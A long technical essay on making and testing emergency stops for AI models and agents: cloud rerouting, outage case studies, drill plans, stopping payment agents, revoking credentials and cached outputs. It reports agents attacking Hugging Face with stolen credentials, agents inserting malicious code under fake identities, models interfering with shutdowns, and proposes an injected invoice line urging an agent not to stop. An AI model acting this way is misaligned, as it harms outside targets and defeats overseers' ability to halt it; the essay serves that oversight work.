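*Chaos Kong* (Bramus, 2015) reproduces a Netflix chart in which one American region goes down, another takes over its load, and the line for total traffic stays smooth. That is a success for Netflix, but in a stop test of an AI model, the same line would mean that the model had kept answering everyone.

Cloud providers build this rerouting into the way they sell models. On Amazon Bedrock, customers can send a request to Claude Fable 5 in up to three ways. An in-region request stays in one region, for customers with strict compliance rules. A geographic request can go to any participating region in the same part of the world, and a global request can go anywhere. Of the 33 regions listed in Amazon's documentation, 27 offer only the global option, and only Northern Virginia offers all three.

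If Amazon stopped every Fable 5 server in Frankfurt, where only the global option exists, a customer there would still get replies because Bedrock would send the requests to other regions. If Amazon made the Frankfurt interface refuse requests instead, the customer could use the interface in Paris. A tester could check a true regional stop only in Northern Virginia, using in-region requests, which Bedrock does not send to other regions.

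Outside testers also have trouble finding out where a reply came from. Ansari notes that the major providers' regional records show where a request entered and how the provider routed it, but don't prove which hardware did the computing. On Google's cloud, customers can log requests to partner companies' models only if they send them to a regional address, not the global one. Evidence that a region's servers have stopped therefore has to come mainly from the cloud provider's own records.

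Rerouting also keeps a regional drill from revealing the extra traffic that retries would cause in a full stop. Much customer software automatically retries failed requests. In a regional drill, the second attempt usually succeeds elsewhere. In a full stop, every attempt fails, so software that tries four times before giving up sends four times as many requests while engineers are trying to confirm the stop over the same network.

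The effects of stopping one site can spread to others. On October 20, 2026, one of the zones in Google's London region lost power. Google Cloud (2026) reported that the redirected work overloaded the neighboring zones and caused errors across the region, and that some services there depended on components in the dead zone. Users of Google's data-processing service could not cancel jobs in that zone until it came back. Similarly, a region that is unreachable when a stop command goes out may come back hours later with model X still enabled. A drill can check for this by disconnecting one region in the duplicate environment before the command and reconnecting it afterward.

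### Faults that earlier passes had missed

On June 12, 2025, Google Cloud's interfaces failed in every region at once. Google's report, as Ventrata reproduces it, traces the failure to Service Control, the system that checks whether each incoming request has permission and is within its quota. On May 29, Google had begun installing new code in Service Control one region at a time, without trouble. The faulty part of the code ran only after a certain kind of policy change, and none arrived during the installation. Two weeks later, one arrived with some fields left blank by mistake. Google copies these policies to every region within seconds, so Service Control began crashing everywhere.

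Google installed the code gradually but had not arranged to switch the new feature on gradually, and it concedes that doing so would have caught the fault in testing. *When Red Buttons Arent Enough* (Congdon, 2025) calls this gap in the rollout the most embarrassing admission in Google's report.

A regional stop drill can miss a fault in the same way. If model X's control plane has one command for stopping a single region and another for stopping all of them, twenty successful regional drills would leave the second command untested. Testers can run that command harmlessly on a version of the model that has no customers.

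Google had built a "red button" for switching off the part of Service Control that failed. Engineers identified the cause within ten minutes and were ready to send out the command after about 25, and it had reached every region after 40. These times are useful because they come from a real emergency, although another company's stop might be much faster on a healthy network. The outage also took down Google's public status page, so the first notice came about an hour after the crashes began, and some customers' own monitoring failed too. Testers should therefore send their probes from outside the cloud they are testing.

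BTW Media's *One policy every region* points out that many workloads already running on Google's cloud kept working, while the tools for inspecting and changing them were widely impaired. A developer running its model on servers rented there could have been unable to send a stop command while the model kept running.

Six months later, Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, had an outage that began with a kill switch. According to Cloudflare (2025), its engineers were changing its web firewall on December 5 to protect customers from a newly disclosed vulnerability. An internal testing tool could not handle the change, so they followed the standard procedure and turned the tool off with the kill switch. They had used the switch several times before, but never on a rule with the action "execute", which runs another set of rules.

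The switch correctly skipped the rule, but code that ran later looked for the skipped rule's result, found nothing and failed. The failure lasted about 25 minutes and affected customers who account for about 28 percent of Cloudflare's web traffic. Alerts reached staff within three minutes, and reversing the change took another 21.

The faulty code had been there for years. An engineer calculating a confidence limit would have counted the switch's earlier successes, but none had tested this kind of rule. Cloudflare was also running two versions of the software that handles its traffic, and only the older one failed, so a drill on the newer version would have passed. For model X, the equivalent might be a stop command that engineers have often used on chat requests but never on overnight jobs or on a version that a customer has fine-tuned.

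A stop test usually checks whether anything keeps running when it should not. At Cloudflare, the tool activated as intended but also took down other services. Testers should therefore also monitor the developer's other models during a drill.

Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025), a reliability engineer's blog post, still strongly favors kill switches because systems will always behave unexpectedly at some point, and engineers can respond better when they have more controls over a running system. The outage shows that each control also needs testing.

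Cloudflare sends kill-switch commands through a system that reaches its entire network within seconds. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* notes that an earlier global change, to database permissions, had also caused an outage in November. Cloudflare then put a repair plan called "Code Orange: Fail Small" ahead of all other work. Both Cloudflare and Google promised to send out settings in stages, with checks along the way.

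Those promises conflict with the needs of an emergency stop. If a stop command had to go through twenty regions one at a time, taking five minutes in each, the last region would stop an hour and forty minutes after the command.

Both companies also promised to make certain checks "fail open", letting requests through when the check itself breaks. That keeps websites running, but the furnace valve does the opposite and closes when it loses its signal. Suppose a developer stops model X by having the permission check refuse every request for it. If the check breaks and fails open, the model starts answering again. The developer can exempt the stop command from staged release and make this check fail closed, but then a faulty command reaches every region at once, as Cloudflare's did. A drill needs to test whether both exemptions work.

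### A drill plan for a model sold through three clouds

Suppose the developer sells model X through its own interface and through three clouds, A, B and C, each offering it in four regions. The old Wednesday drill stopped one region that served the developer's interface and tested only ordinary accounts. The developer could replace it with four kinds of drill.

| Drill | What engineers stop | What testers observe | What a pass supports |
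|---|---|---|---|
| Regional, monthly | Model X in one region of each cloud for 30 minutes, without draining it first | Requests that cannot leave the region; each cloud's count of requests processed after the command; errors in other regions and models | Servers in those three regions carry out the command under that night's conditions |
| Customer group, monthly | Access for 500 accounts of different kinds, everywhere at once | Requests from those accounts to all four interfaces, by regional, geographic and global routes | No tested route stays open to those kinds of account |
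| Version, quarterly | One old version, on every interface | The last reply and first refusal on each interface, and whether another model answers under the old name | The developer and all three clouds can withdraw a version worldwide, in the time measured |
| Duplicate, quarterly | A complete copy of the service, with its control plane overloaded and one region disconnected | Whether any server answers, including the disconnected region after it returns | The command works in the copy under conditions too risky to create for real customers |

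For the regional drill, the developer can adapt the region-draining routine in Hackread's *From Chaos to Control*. Engineers record normal behavior for 10 to 15 minutes, move traffic out of the region in steps, keep it away for a time, then restore it and check that everything has returned to normal. They abort if errors or delays pass a set limit. A stop drill keeps the recording, the abort limit and the final check, but cuts off the servers in one step.

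On the night of the drill, testers start sending requests at 2:00 am and start a long overnight job in each region. At 2:15 the coordinator phones the engineer on duty, who has not been told which regions to expect, and asks for the stop. Timing starts with that call. The engineer gets approval, finds the right commands and sends them at 2:21. New requests fail from 2:22 in region A1 and from 2:23 in B1 and C1, but the overnight job in C1 runs until 2:40.

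The developer can now claim that, on a night with ordinary staffing, three named regions refused new requests within eight minutes of the call. The 25-minute limit for work in flight comes from a single job. The result doesn't support a claim that model X can be stopped in eight minutes, because customers who used global routes got replies from the other nine regions throughout the drill. Only customers whose rules keep their data in A1, B1 or C1 lost service. The developer should warn them that a drill will happen, without telling its own engineers the date.

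The schedule tests a different region in each cloud every month, so it covers all twelve regions in four months. If a forgotten setting makes one region ignore the command, a drill that always used the same three regions would have a one-in-four chance of ever including that region. The rotating schedule would reveal the fault within four months, and after two and a half on average.

The drill conditions should rotate as well, for example between day and night, with and without notice, and with all systems normal or one under repair. Google's London outage is a good argument for testing during repairs. A test of the backup generators on October 14 had found a problem, and engineers disconnected one of the two power feeds to fix it. When the other feed failed six days later, the control logic detected voltage on the disconnected line, treated power as available and never started the generators.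 The standby controller ran the same logic, so it did not start them either.

Three conditions with two settings each make eight combinations, and testing all of them in twelve regions would take 96 drills, or 32 months at three a month. Giving each region two drills, with every setting reversed in the second, would take 24 drills, or eight months. For example, a region could have a daytime drill with notice and normal systems, then a night drill without notice and during a repair. Each region's drills would then cover both settings of each condition, and if the developer divides the four possible pairs evenly among the regions, each of the eight combinations occurs in three regions.

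The rotation only covers conditions that someone thought to list. Cloudflare's engineers could have tested their kill switch in every data center and at every hour of the day without trying it on an "execute" rule. So the developer should add a drill whenever model X gains a new kind of request, account or server software. The regions also still share a control plane, so rotation doesn't make them independent.

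None of the drills on live customers stops everything at once. The version drill comes closest, but an old version carries too little traffic to show what happens when all of model X's customers lose it together. The developer could make the drill harder by withdrawing a version soon after its replacement comes out, when perhaps a third of customers still use it. Their requests would move to another model within minutes, as many did when Fable 5 disappeared in June, and the developer would learn whether that model could handle the extra load.

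## Stopping agents in the middle of a task

When a developer withdraws a model, an agent that relies on it may switch to another model and carry on, as Gene Kim's agents did in June, or halt with its work half finished. The harm depends largely on when the stop arrives.

Suppose a hardware wholesaler pays its suppliers through an agent built on model X. For an invoice of $1,840, the task has five steps:

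1. The harness sends the invoice to the model, which replies with a request for the matching purchase order.
2. The harness fetches the order and locks the invoice in the accounting system, so that nobody else can pay it at the same time.
3. The model compares the two documents and replies with a request to pay $1,840.
4. The harness sends a payment instruction to the bank.
5. The bank confirms the payment, and the harness marks the invoice as paid and releases the lock.

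At the end of the month, the agent has hundreds of invoices to pay. It starts five sub-agents, gives each a share, and schedules a job for 2 am to retry any failed payments.

### Four moments in one payment

If the stop arrives in step 3, while the model is writing its request to pay, the reply breaks off and nothing reaches the bank. The invoice stays locked and the harness keeps running. It will probably treat the broken reply as a network fault and try again, perhaps with a different model. Some harnesses also try to repair incomplete requests, so a request that broke off after the third digit of "1840" could become a valid instruction to pay $184. A harness should discard any request that did not arrive in full.

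A stop between tool calls does the least damage, because each call has either finished or not begun. Only the lock and whatever the harness was holding in memory remain. If the harness shuts down without releasing the lock, a clerk won't be able to pay the invoice by hand. Some harnesses check for a stop order only between tool calls, so an agent running a 20-minute call may stop up to 20 minutes late.

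Once an agent's payment instruction has reached the bank, halting the model does not stop the payment. The bank checked the harness's credentials when the instruction arrived, made its own record of the payment, and processes that record without consulting the agent again. To stop the payment, someone has to send the bank a cancellation, which the bank will accept only while the payment is pending. Gulf News makes the same point about customer records, noting that halting further changes does not correct those an agent has already made.

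The stop may also come in the few seconds after the bank receives the payment instruction and before it confirms the payment. The accounting system then still shows the invoice as unpaid, and whoever takes over the work may pay it again. The usual protection is a unique reference number that the harness attaches to the payment and reuses on every retry, so that the bank can recognize a duplicate. This works only if the harness saved the number before sending the instruction. It also doesn't protect against a clerk paying the invoice again through the bank's website, because the clerk wouldn't know the number.

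Stopping the main agent leaves its five sub-agents running, since each has its own credentials and depends on the main agent only to receive its results. The 2 am job will also still run, because the scheduler will start a new agent at that hour. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion piece about defense, describes a hypothetical military logistics system with the same problem. An operator suspends the system's authority to redirect shipments and the main interface acknowledges the order, but a delegated agent keeps issuing changes through a separate service until it is too late to cancel them.

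The order in which engineers stop the agents matters too. If they stop the sub-agents first, the main agent may treat them as failed and start replacements. If they stop the main agent first, they may lose the only list of what it started. It is safer to block new agents and scheduled jobs, copy the list, stop everything on it, and then search for anything still running.

How often would a stop catch a payment at a bad moment? Suppose each one takes a minute, divided as follows.

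| Stage of one payment | Time | What a sudden stop leaves |
|---|---|---|
| The model writes its replies | 40 seconds | A locked invoice and no payment |
| The harness looks up records | 12 seconds | A locked invoice and no payment |
| The harness waits for the bank to confirm | 3 seconds | A payment of unknown status |
| The harness updates the accounts | 5 seconds | A paid invoice that the accounts show as unpaid |

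Only a stop in the last eight seconds risks a double payment, so a stop at a random moment has about a 13 percent chance of creating that risk for any one agent. Testers who stopped a single agent at random would need 21 drills for a 95 percent chance of hitting those eight seconds. They would do better to watch the bank's records and stop the agent just after the instruction arrives. In a real stop of 200 such agents, about 27 would be in the last eight seconds.

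### Abrupt and orderly stops

In an abrupt stop, engineers kill the harness and the model wherever they are in the task. In an orderly stop, the system finishes the current step, saves the state of the work, releases the locks and hands over to a person. Perez points out that an escalator's stop button is generally safe to press but can still injure riders because it takes effect at once.

Ordinary software can carry out an orderly stop without the model's help. For the wholesaler, the harness would wait for the bank's confirmation, update the accounts, and list which invoices were paid, which were not started and which had an unclear status. It would release the locks on all but the unclear ones, which nobody should pay until a clerk has checked with the bank. Asking the model to write the handover note instead is riskier, especially if staff stopped the agent because it was misbehaving.

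"Finish the current step" needs a precise meaning. If all 200 agents finish the payment they are working on, the 173 or so that have not yet sent an instruction will send one after the stop command, for a total of about $318,000 at $1,840 each. If someone has tricked the agents into paying a fraudulent supplier, the orderly stop sends that supplier more money. A better rule is that agents may not send new payments after the command, but the harness may finish recording those already sent. With the times in the table, this takes eight seconds and leaves no payment's status unclear, provided the bank answers on time. If the harness has not finished after, say, 30 seconds, a separate system should kill it.

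Hemingway (2026) tried both kinds of stop in code and described the results in *Four experiments in AI agent kill switches*, a post on a personal technology blog. The experiments covered a hard stop from outside the agent, a spending ceiling, a pause for human approval, and a "pattern breaker" for agents stuck in a loop. Hemingway recommends controls that fail closed and cover a company's whole fleet of agents. For a payment agent, failing closed would mean the harness halts if it cannot read the stop setting. A spending ceiling would need to cover payments as well as the cost of running the model, because an agent can order a very large payment with a few cents' worth of computing.

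Companies that retire an agent permanently have time for a more careful procedure. In IT Brew's *How to decommission an AI agent*, Guy Bourgault of the technology-services firm Concentrix recommends reviewing the agent's last 60 days of activity to find out who uses it and which other agents it works with. He also advises deactivating the agent without deleting it, and archiving its prompts and other settings so that staff can restore it quickly. There is no time for such a review in an emergency, but a company that keeps an up-to-date record of each agent's users and connections would know what to stop and whom to warn.

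The safe end state depends on the task. Suppose another of the wholesaler's agents is moving the company's stock-control software to a new programming language. An abrupt stop is harmless while the agent edits a separate copy of the code, because the warehouse still uses the old version. But if the agent is halfway through converting the live stock database, an abrupt stop may leave half the records in a format that neither version can read. The safe choice is then to finish the conversion or reverse it, and engineers have to decide which before the agent starts.

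How quickly staff should stop an agent also depends on why they are stopping it. If a court or regulator orders a model's withdrawal, a few seconds of bookkeeping by ordinary software do little harm. If an attacker has taken over the agent, its records may be false, so staff need to cut it off at once and reconstruct what it did from the bank's records.

### Stops that do not need the agent's cooperation

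An orderly stop relies on the harness. If the harness is faulty or somebody else controls it, staff need a way to stop the agent from outside the harness. In controlled experiments, some models have interfered with attempts to shut down other agents, though Financial Express' *AI 'kill switch' explained* cautions that this does not show they would resist a real shutdown.

On August 20, 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published advice on running AI agents after several incidents in which models had taken unsanctioned actions. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the advice is interim and that formal guidance will replace it. CIR Magazine's *NCSC* quotes the advice as asking organizations to be able to "pull the plug" rapidly. According to Gulf News's summary, the NCSC warns that ending the agent's own processes may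 not be enough, and that organizations may also have to restrict network access and interrupt the links between agents and the infrastructure that runs their models.

The wholesaler could make the cut in three places.

| Action | What stops | What may carry on |
|---|---|---|
| Revoke the agent's credentials at the bank and in the accounting system | New payments and new changes to the accounts | The model and harness, which may keep trying; payments that the bank has accepted |
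| Cut the harness's network access | Every outside tool, including any that nobody listed | Programs on the harness's own machine; sub-agents on other machines; payments that the bank has accepted |
| Cut the link between the harness and the model | New decisions by that model | Tool calls under way; scheduled jobs; the harness, if it can reach another model |

Revoking credentials lets the wholesaler stop payments while leaving read-only access to the accounts, but it works only if staff know which credentials the agent holds. If several agents share a key, revoking it stops them all. If an agent uses a clerk's account, revoking that locks out the clerk who should be taking over. Shanti Greene of the AI company AnswerRocket, also interviewed by IT Brew, therefore recommends a separate key for each agent. IT Brew also quotes Brian Trzupek of the security company DigiCert, who suggests giving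 each agent workload its own identity on the cloud platform and revoking its access with the platform's existing controls.

A network cut doesn't require a complete list of credentials, but it also blocks the bank's confirmations, so the wholesaler can't tell whether a payment in the three-second wait went through. The cut may also prevent the harness from sending its logs, so the wholesaler should store them elsewhere as the agent works.

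Preparation makes both cuts easier. SC Media UK reports that the NCSC wants networks to block agents' connections by default and allow only those on an approved list. Staff can also use that list to see where to check after a stop. DIGIT adds that organizations should consider everything an agent could access or influence, including computing infrastructure, credentials and data. For particularly high-risk work, the NCSC prefers an isolated environment with tools and information downloaded in advance, so there is no network link to cut.

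The NCSC also recommends short-lived credentials. If the wholesaler's agents must renew their bank credentials every ten minutes, an agent that staff cannot find will lose access within ten minutes after renewals stop. This resembles the furnace valve, though some systems still accept a cached permission after the credential expires or staff revoke it.

### Who stopped the agents in July 2026

The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents shows how long it can take to find out whom to ask to stop an agent. OpenAI had an early warning on June 27, when a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity during an evaluation, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Responders traced the activity to agents using an improvised message board, and on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. In early July the agents caused an outage on one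 of OpenAI's internal systems, according to the company's technical report on the incident. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI resumed its evaluations on July 7.

The attack began two days later and ended on July 13, according to the timeline that Fortune (2026) compiled from Hugging Face's account. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face stopped the attack two days after detecting it. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says OpenAI did not know that its agents were attacking Hugging Face.

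Hugging Face could defend its own systems without the owner's help, so it didn't need to know whose agents they were. But a target's defenses protect only that target, and only OpenAI could stop the agents themselves. Axios reports that the agents also got into a Modal Labs customer's environment and an account on another service.

OpenAI took another week to recognize them. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and OpenAI got in touch without realizing that it was responsible. On July 19, OpenAI found signs of an attack inside its own systems and began revoking credentials. The next day it asked Hugging Face to help revoke some Hugging Face credentials it had found in its investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them, and OpenAI realized that the two companies were investigating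 the same incident.

News reports give different figures for this delay because they measure it from different events. OpenAI identified its agents 11 days after the attack began, seven days after it ended and four days after Hugging Face made it public. METR and Redwood Research, two research organizations that OpenAI asked to review the incident, examined only July 7 to 13. Accounts of the June alert and of the search for the agents' owner therefore rest largely on OpenAI's own reports.

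The NCSC advises companies to make agents' actions attributable to a specific system or user, according to CIR Magazine. If OpenAI's agents had identified themselves in every request, Hugging Face could have contacted the company on the day it noticed them. But an agent that uses stolen credentials, as these did, appears under someone else's name, so a company running agents should also keep a record of every outside address they contact and search it when another company reports an attack.

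A stop can be much faster when the owner is watching. On July 28, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, noticed unusual data transfers during a cybersecurity evaluation. Eurasia Review reports that the institute ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. The agents had taken unsanctioned actions on the internet in 10 of 122 runs. The comparison somewhat favors the institute, because it had deliberately given the agents internet access and so knew which machines could reach outside.

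Even this quick stop could not undo what the agents had already sent. One of them had tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created fake identities to get it approved. A human maintainer rejected the code, but if the maintainer had still been reviewing it when the institute switched the agent off, the proposal would have stayed open.

### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

OpenAI's later rule requires responders to pause the activity unless they find within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. The rule applies only to the most severe of the automated alerts that page the company's researchers and security engineers. OpenAI described it to members of Congress in a September 2 letter, which Digital Trends summarizes.

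In June, staff let the evaluation continue because they saw no need to stop it, whereas the rule makes pausing the default. The June responders had found real activity, so they could hardly have called the alert false. Whether the rule would have paused that evaluation depends on the severity rating the monitoring tool would have given the message board.

Agents can do a lot in half an hour. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions in the July attack, most of which failed. Spread evenly over four days, that is about 90 every half hour. The wholesaler's five sub-agents each pay one invoice a minute, so they could complete 150 payments in the same time. A company whose agents move money may need to pause them as soon as an alert arrives and investigate afterward.

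The rule also depends on someone answering the page, since the agents keep running if no one does. OpenAI told Congress that it eventually wants its monitoring systems to shut down activity automatically if they detect a serious enough problem.

False alarms will sometimes trigger an automatic stop. This causes only a delay if the agents can resume where they left off, but if the stop kills them in the middle of payments, staff may spend a day sorting out the accounts. Companies can therefore let a monitor pause agents on fairly weak evidence and leave the decision to kill them to people.

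An OpenAI post on models that work for long periods describes a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of a model's actions for signs that it is getting around a restriction. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who may let the model continue if the alarm was false. But the user wants the task done, and so has a reason to let the model continue even if the alarm was real. For payments, someone other than the person who started the task should approve the restart.

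Finally, responders can act only on activity that the monitoring covers. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, OpenAI now monitors all training and evaluation that involves tools for models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol, and all use of its newer model Astra. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring takes roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the activity being monitored. That coverage does not include agents that customers run on older models, so the owners of those agents need their own monitors and rules for stopping them.

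### The stand-down drill

An opinion piece in Homeland Security Newswire calls for testing agents as a team with a "stand-down drill", in which an organization tells its agents to stop and then checks that they can no longer access systems and are no longer doing anything. The article argues that organizations, especially in national security and critical infrastructure, should not give agents access to systems until the agents pass the drill.

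Team drills can reveal problems that drills on single agents miss, even if no agent misbehaves. When one of the wholesaler's sub-agents stops, ordinary queue software may reassign its unfinished invoices to the other four. Each agent might pass an individual drill, yet the team would keep paying invoices until somebody stopped the queue.

Tsipursky describes a similar drill for broadband companies in *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*. An employee asks a test agent to make several harmless simulated changes, including a pending message to a vendor and a queued account update, and then withdraws its permission halfway through. Testers check independently whether the queued actions stopped, the credentials became invalid, the delegated tasks ended, and the logs recorded it all.

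The wholesaler could combine the two proposals:

1. Engineers set up a test copy of the accounting system and a simulated bank that holds each payment for ten minutes. The main agent receives 60 invoices, starts its five sub-agents and schedules the 2 am job.
2. Testers wait until at least one payment instruction has reached the bank without a confirmation. They then tell the main agent to stop, but leave every credential valid.
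3. Engineers reset the test and run it again. This time they revoke the credentials and tell the agents nothing.
4. After each run, testers compare the bank's records with the accounts, invoice by invoice, and list every agent and job still active.
5. Engineers move the test system's clock to 2 am and check whether the scheduled job starts.

The two runs need to be separate because a combined test would hide a failure. If testers told the agents to stop and revoked their credentials at the same time, payments would end even if the agents had ignored the order, so the result would not show whether both measures had worked.

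Moving the clock solves a problem with the requirement that agents are "no longer doing anything". An hour of inactivity in the afternoon doesn't show whether a job will still run at 2 am or on the last day of the month. Testers could also read the scheduler's list of jobs, but that would miss jobs that an agent had scheduled on another system.

Tsipursky also suggests hiding a malicious instruction in a document that the agent must read. The wholesaler could add a sentence to one invoice saying that company policy forbids interrupting a payment run. An agent that obeyed this sentence might fail the test run in which testers tell it to stop. It should still pass the test run with revoked credentials, because the bank refuses the payment whatever the agent has read.

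A simulated bank differs from a real one in its delays and its rules for cancelling payments. The organization also cannot show that agents will give up access to live systems until the agents have it. Tsipursky proposes expanding access gradually, with successful tests justifying more permissions and failed tests leading to repairs. The wholesaler might begin with payments under $100 and repeat the drill with real money before raising the limit or giving the agents a new tool.

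Eurasia Review adds a requirement that operators show they can continue essential work without the AI. The wholesaler's drill should therefore end with a clerk paying the ten most urgent invoices by hand from the agents' handover list. If the clerk pays one of them twice, the handover has failed, even if every agent stopped.

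## Cached outputs and permissions that outlast the stop command

After a developer shuts down every server that runs model X, customers may still receive its answers from copies kept on other computers. Computers also keep copies of permissions, so a booking system may still accept an agent after staff have withdrawn its access. How long this lasts depends mostly on each copy's time to live.

*HTTP Caching* (Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke), the internet standard for storing web responses, defines a copy as fresh while its age is less than its lifetime. A cache can reuse a fresh copy without contacting the server that produced it, so a stop command sent to that server does not affect the copy.

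### Saved answers and prompt caches

The travel agency's customers ask the same questions every day, such as how much luggage they may bring. The agency can pay for model X's answer once and reuse it. Cloudflare sells a gateway that saves answers for a period the agency chooses, from 60 seconds to one month. During that period, an identical request gets the saved answer and never reaches the model. By default, the gateway looks up saved answers partly by the model's name. If the agency's app switches to another model, it stops receiving model X's old answers. If it keeps requesting model X, it may receive them until they expire, which could be weeks after the stop.

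API7's *Response Caching* describes an optional gateway feature that also reuses cached answers for similar questions, so a customer can get an old answer without repeating an earlier question word for word. Helicone stores complete responses on Cloudflare's worldwide network, outside both the developer's systems and the app's.

When a model reads a long prompt, it calculates intermediate numbers that it uses to write a reply. Unlike an output cache, a provider's prompt cache saves these numbers so that the model can skip that work when another request begins with the same text.

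Cache lifetimes vary by provider. OpenAI keeps entries for at least 30 minutes, or at least 12 hours at a higher price. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* gives a default of five minutes, renewed at each use, and a one-hour option. AWS lists the same two periods for Claude Fable 5.1. Microsoft's *prompt caching* gives a limit of one hour after the last use, or 24 hours with extended storage.

None of these caches can keep a stopped model answering, because they hold processed input and the model still has to compute every reply. According to Anthropic's *prompt caching*, a page for users of its coding tool, each model has its own cache, so another model can't use the entries either. Prompt caches therefore don't extend the time a stop takes, although they would matter to a claim that the provider had deleted customers' data.

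An overseer who confuses the two kinds of cache might read about a 24-hour prompt cache and demand an unnecessary day of observation. A developer whose own cache lasts five minutes might make the same mistake and overlook a customer's gateway that keeps answers for a month.

### Pages held by content networks

A content delivery network keeps copies of web pages on servers near their readers. Most AI replies are never stored there, because many caches store only the results of ordinary page requests (GET requests), while apps usually send questions to a model by another method. A shared cache also must not reuse a reply to a request that carried login credentials unless the reply explicitly allows it.

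Published pages are more likely to outlast the stop command. Suppose the agency's website has a guide to Lisbon that model X rewrites whenever the content network requests a new copy. If the page specifies no lifetime, the network may estimate one, typically 10 percent of the time since the page last changed. A guide that had not changed for 50 days could stay in the cache for another five days.

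Stopping a model can cause caches to serve its output for longer. Nottingham (2010), in *HTTP Cache-Control Extensions for Stale Content*, describes an instruction that lets a cache reuse an expired page if the original server returns an error. In one example, a page is fresh for 10 minutes and can be reused for another 20 if the server returns errors. With those settings, if model X stops and the agency's server starts returning errors, readers could see the old guide until it is 30 minutes old.

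Only errors with the codes 500, 502, 503 and 504 allow caches to fall back on old answers. The refusal that ended access to Fable 5 in June carried the code 404, "not found". A developer can therefore avoid the fallback by choosing a refusal code outside that group, provided the customer's server passes the code on. Caches can store 404 responses too, however, so a probe might receive a saved refusal while the model is running.

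Fielding and colleagues note that a request to update a page clears stored copies only in the caches it passes through. The agency would have to ask its content network to purge the page everywhere. It could also mark the page "must-revalidate", which requires a cache to return an error if its copy has expired and the original server is unreachable. But the copy remains usable until it expires.

### Tokens, lists and finished batches

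To change a flight, the agency's agent presents an access token, a string that proves its permission to use the airline's booking system. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013), the internet standard for cancelling such tokens, describes two common designs. In one, the booking system checks each token with the service that issued it, so a cancellation takes effect at the next check. In the other, the token carries its own permissions, and the booking system accepts it without contacting the issuer.

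A self-contained token usually has an expiry time and a digital signature. The signature proves that a trusted issuer made the token, but not that the issuer still wants it accepted (API Evangelist, 2026). Even if staff have disabled the account, the token works until it expires unless the booking system checks more recent information.

The short-lived credentials that the NCSC recommends limit this delay. The agent renews them with a longer-lasting refresh token. Cancelling the refresh token prevents renewals, but the last access token may still work until it expires. The standard requires issuers to support cancelling refresh tokens but only recommends it for access tokens.

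The issuer's confirmation is also weak evidence, because the issuer sends the same success code whether it has cancelled a token or the token was already invalid. If engineers ran a cancellation script on last month's list of tokens, the script could receive a success code for every one while the agent's current token kept working. A tester should therefore try to use the token after the cancellation. *Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026), a draft standard, proposes a single request that cancels all of a user's tokens, so engineers would not need a complete list. But the request goes to the issuer, so a booking system that never contacts the issuer would have to be notified of the cancellation some other way.

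The developer's own servers also keep copies of permissions. Checking with the control plane on every request would be slow, so each inference server might store the list of models it is allowed to run and refresh it every 60 seconds. A stop would then reach the last server within about a minute. But this limit holds only if servers stop answering when they cannot refresh their lists. If they keep using the old list during a control-plane failure, as many large services do by design, the stop may not take effect until the control plane recovers.

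Customers can submit thousands of documents as a batch job and collect the results later. Downloading those results does not require a running model. If a batch finishes at 9:30 am and model X stops at 10:00, a customer may still be able to download the answers at 6 pm, depending on how long the provider stores them. A developer that claims no output will reach customers after the stop must also block these downloads.

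### How long a test has to watch

Testers must keep watching for longer than the longest lifetime of any copy inside the stop boundary. Suppose the developer and the travel agency jointly claim that, after a stop, model X gives no more answers through the agency's app and its agent makes no more changes to bookings. At 10:00 am, engineers send the stop command and cancel the agent's refresh token.

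| Copy | Lifetime | What can continue | Latest end |
|---|---|---|---|
| The servers' list of allowed models | 60 seconds | New replies from model X | 10:01 am |
| The agent's access token for the booking system | 15 minutes | Booking changes that the model has already requested | 10:15 am |
| The agency's saved answers | 24 hours | Old answers to repeated questions | 10:01 am the next day |

Testers send the developer's interface a new question every second until 10:05. The last answer arrives 48 seconds after the stop command, and more than four minutes of refusals follow, so the testers record a pass. But the harness can change bookings for another ten minutes, and the app can show model X's cached answers for almost another day.

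If the app receives 6,000 questions a day, spread evenly, and a fifth normally match a saved answer, it reuses about 1,200 answers a day. After the stop, saved answers expire without replacement. If the agency saved them at a steady rate, about half as many questions would match, and customers would still receive about 600 answers from a model that had passed its stop test.

The final time in the table is 10:01 rather than 10:00 because lifetimes can add up. A server may produce an answer 59 seconds after the command, and the agency may then save it for 24 hours. Web caches that follow the HTTP standard avoid this problem among themselves by passing on how long a copy has already been cached, but an app that saves an answer in its own database may start counting again from zero. The observation period should therefore cover the longest possible chain of copies.

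The age of the saved answer also matters. If testers ask a question whose answer the agency saved at 11 o'clock the previous morning, that answer will expire one hour after the stop, and the cache will seem to empty in an hour. They should save a new answer just before the command. Some caches may renew an answer's lifetime each time someone uses it. A popular answer might then never expire, and the testers' own probes could delay its expiry, so they should save several answers and use each one only once.

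Testers can watch for a day without a day-long outage. The developer can restore model X for most customers after ten minutes but keep a few test accounts and a test copy of the agency's app cut off until the next morning. Testers can send a probe through these every few minutes, and one more shortly after the last cached copy should have expired.

For an app that saves answers for a month, even this test would take a month. The developer could limit by contract how long apps keep answers, purge saved answers as part of the stop, or leave them outside the boundary and say so. A purge allows a shorter test but clears only the caches that someone has listed, so an occasional long test is still useful for finding the others.

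### Outputs that do not expire

Emails, published text, merged code (code accepted into the main version of a program) and changed records do not expire. Stopping model X does not remove or change them, and each has to be corrected separately.

| Output | Correction | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Published text | Delete or correct it, then purge the cached copies | Copies on other websites and pages already open in a browser |
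| Merged code | Reverse the change, then rebuild and reinstall the program | Later code that depends on it, and customers who have not updated |
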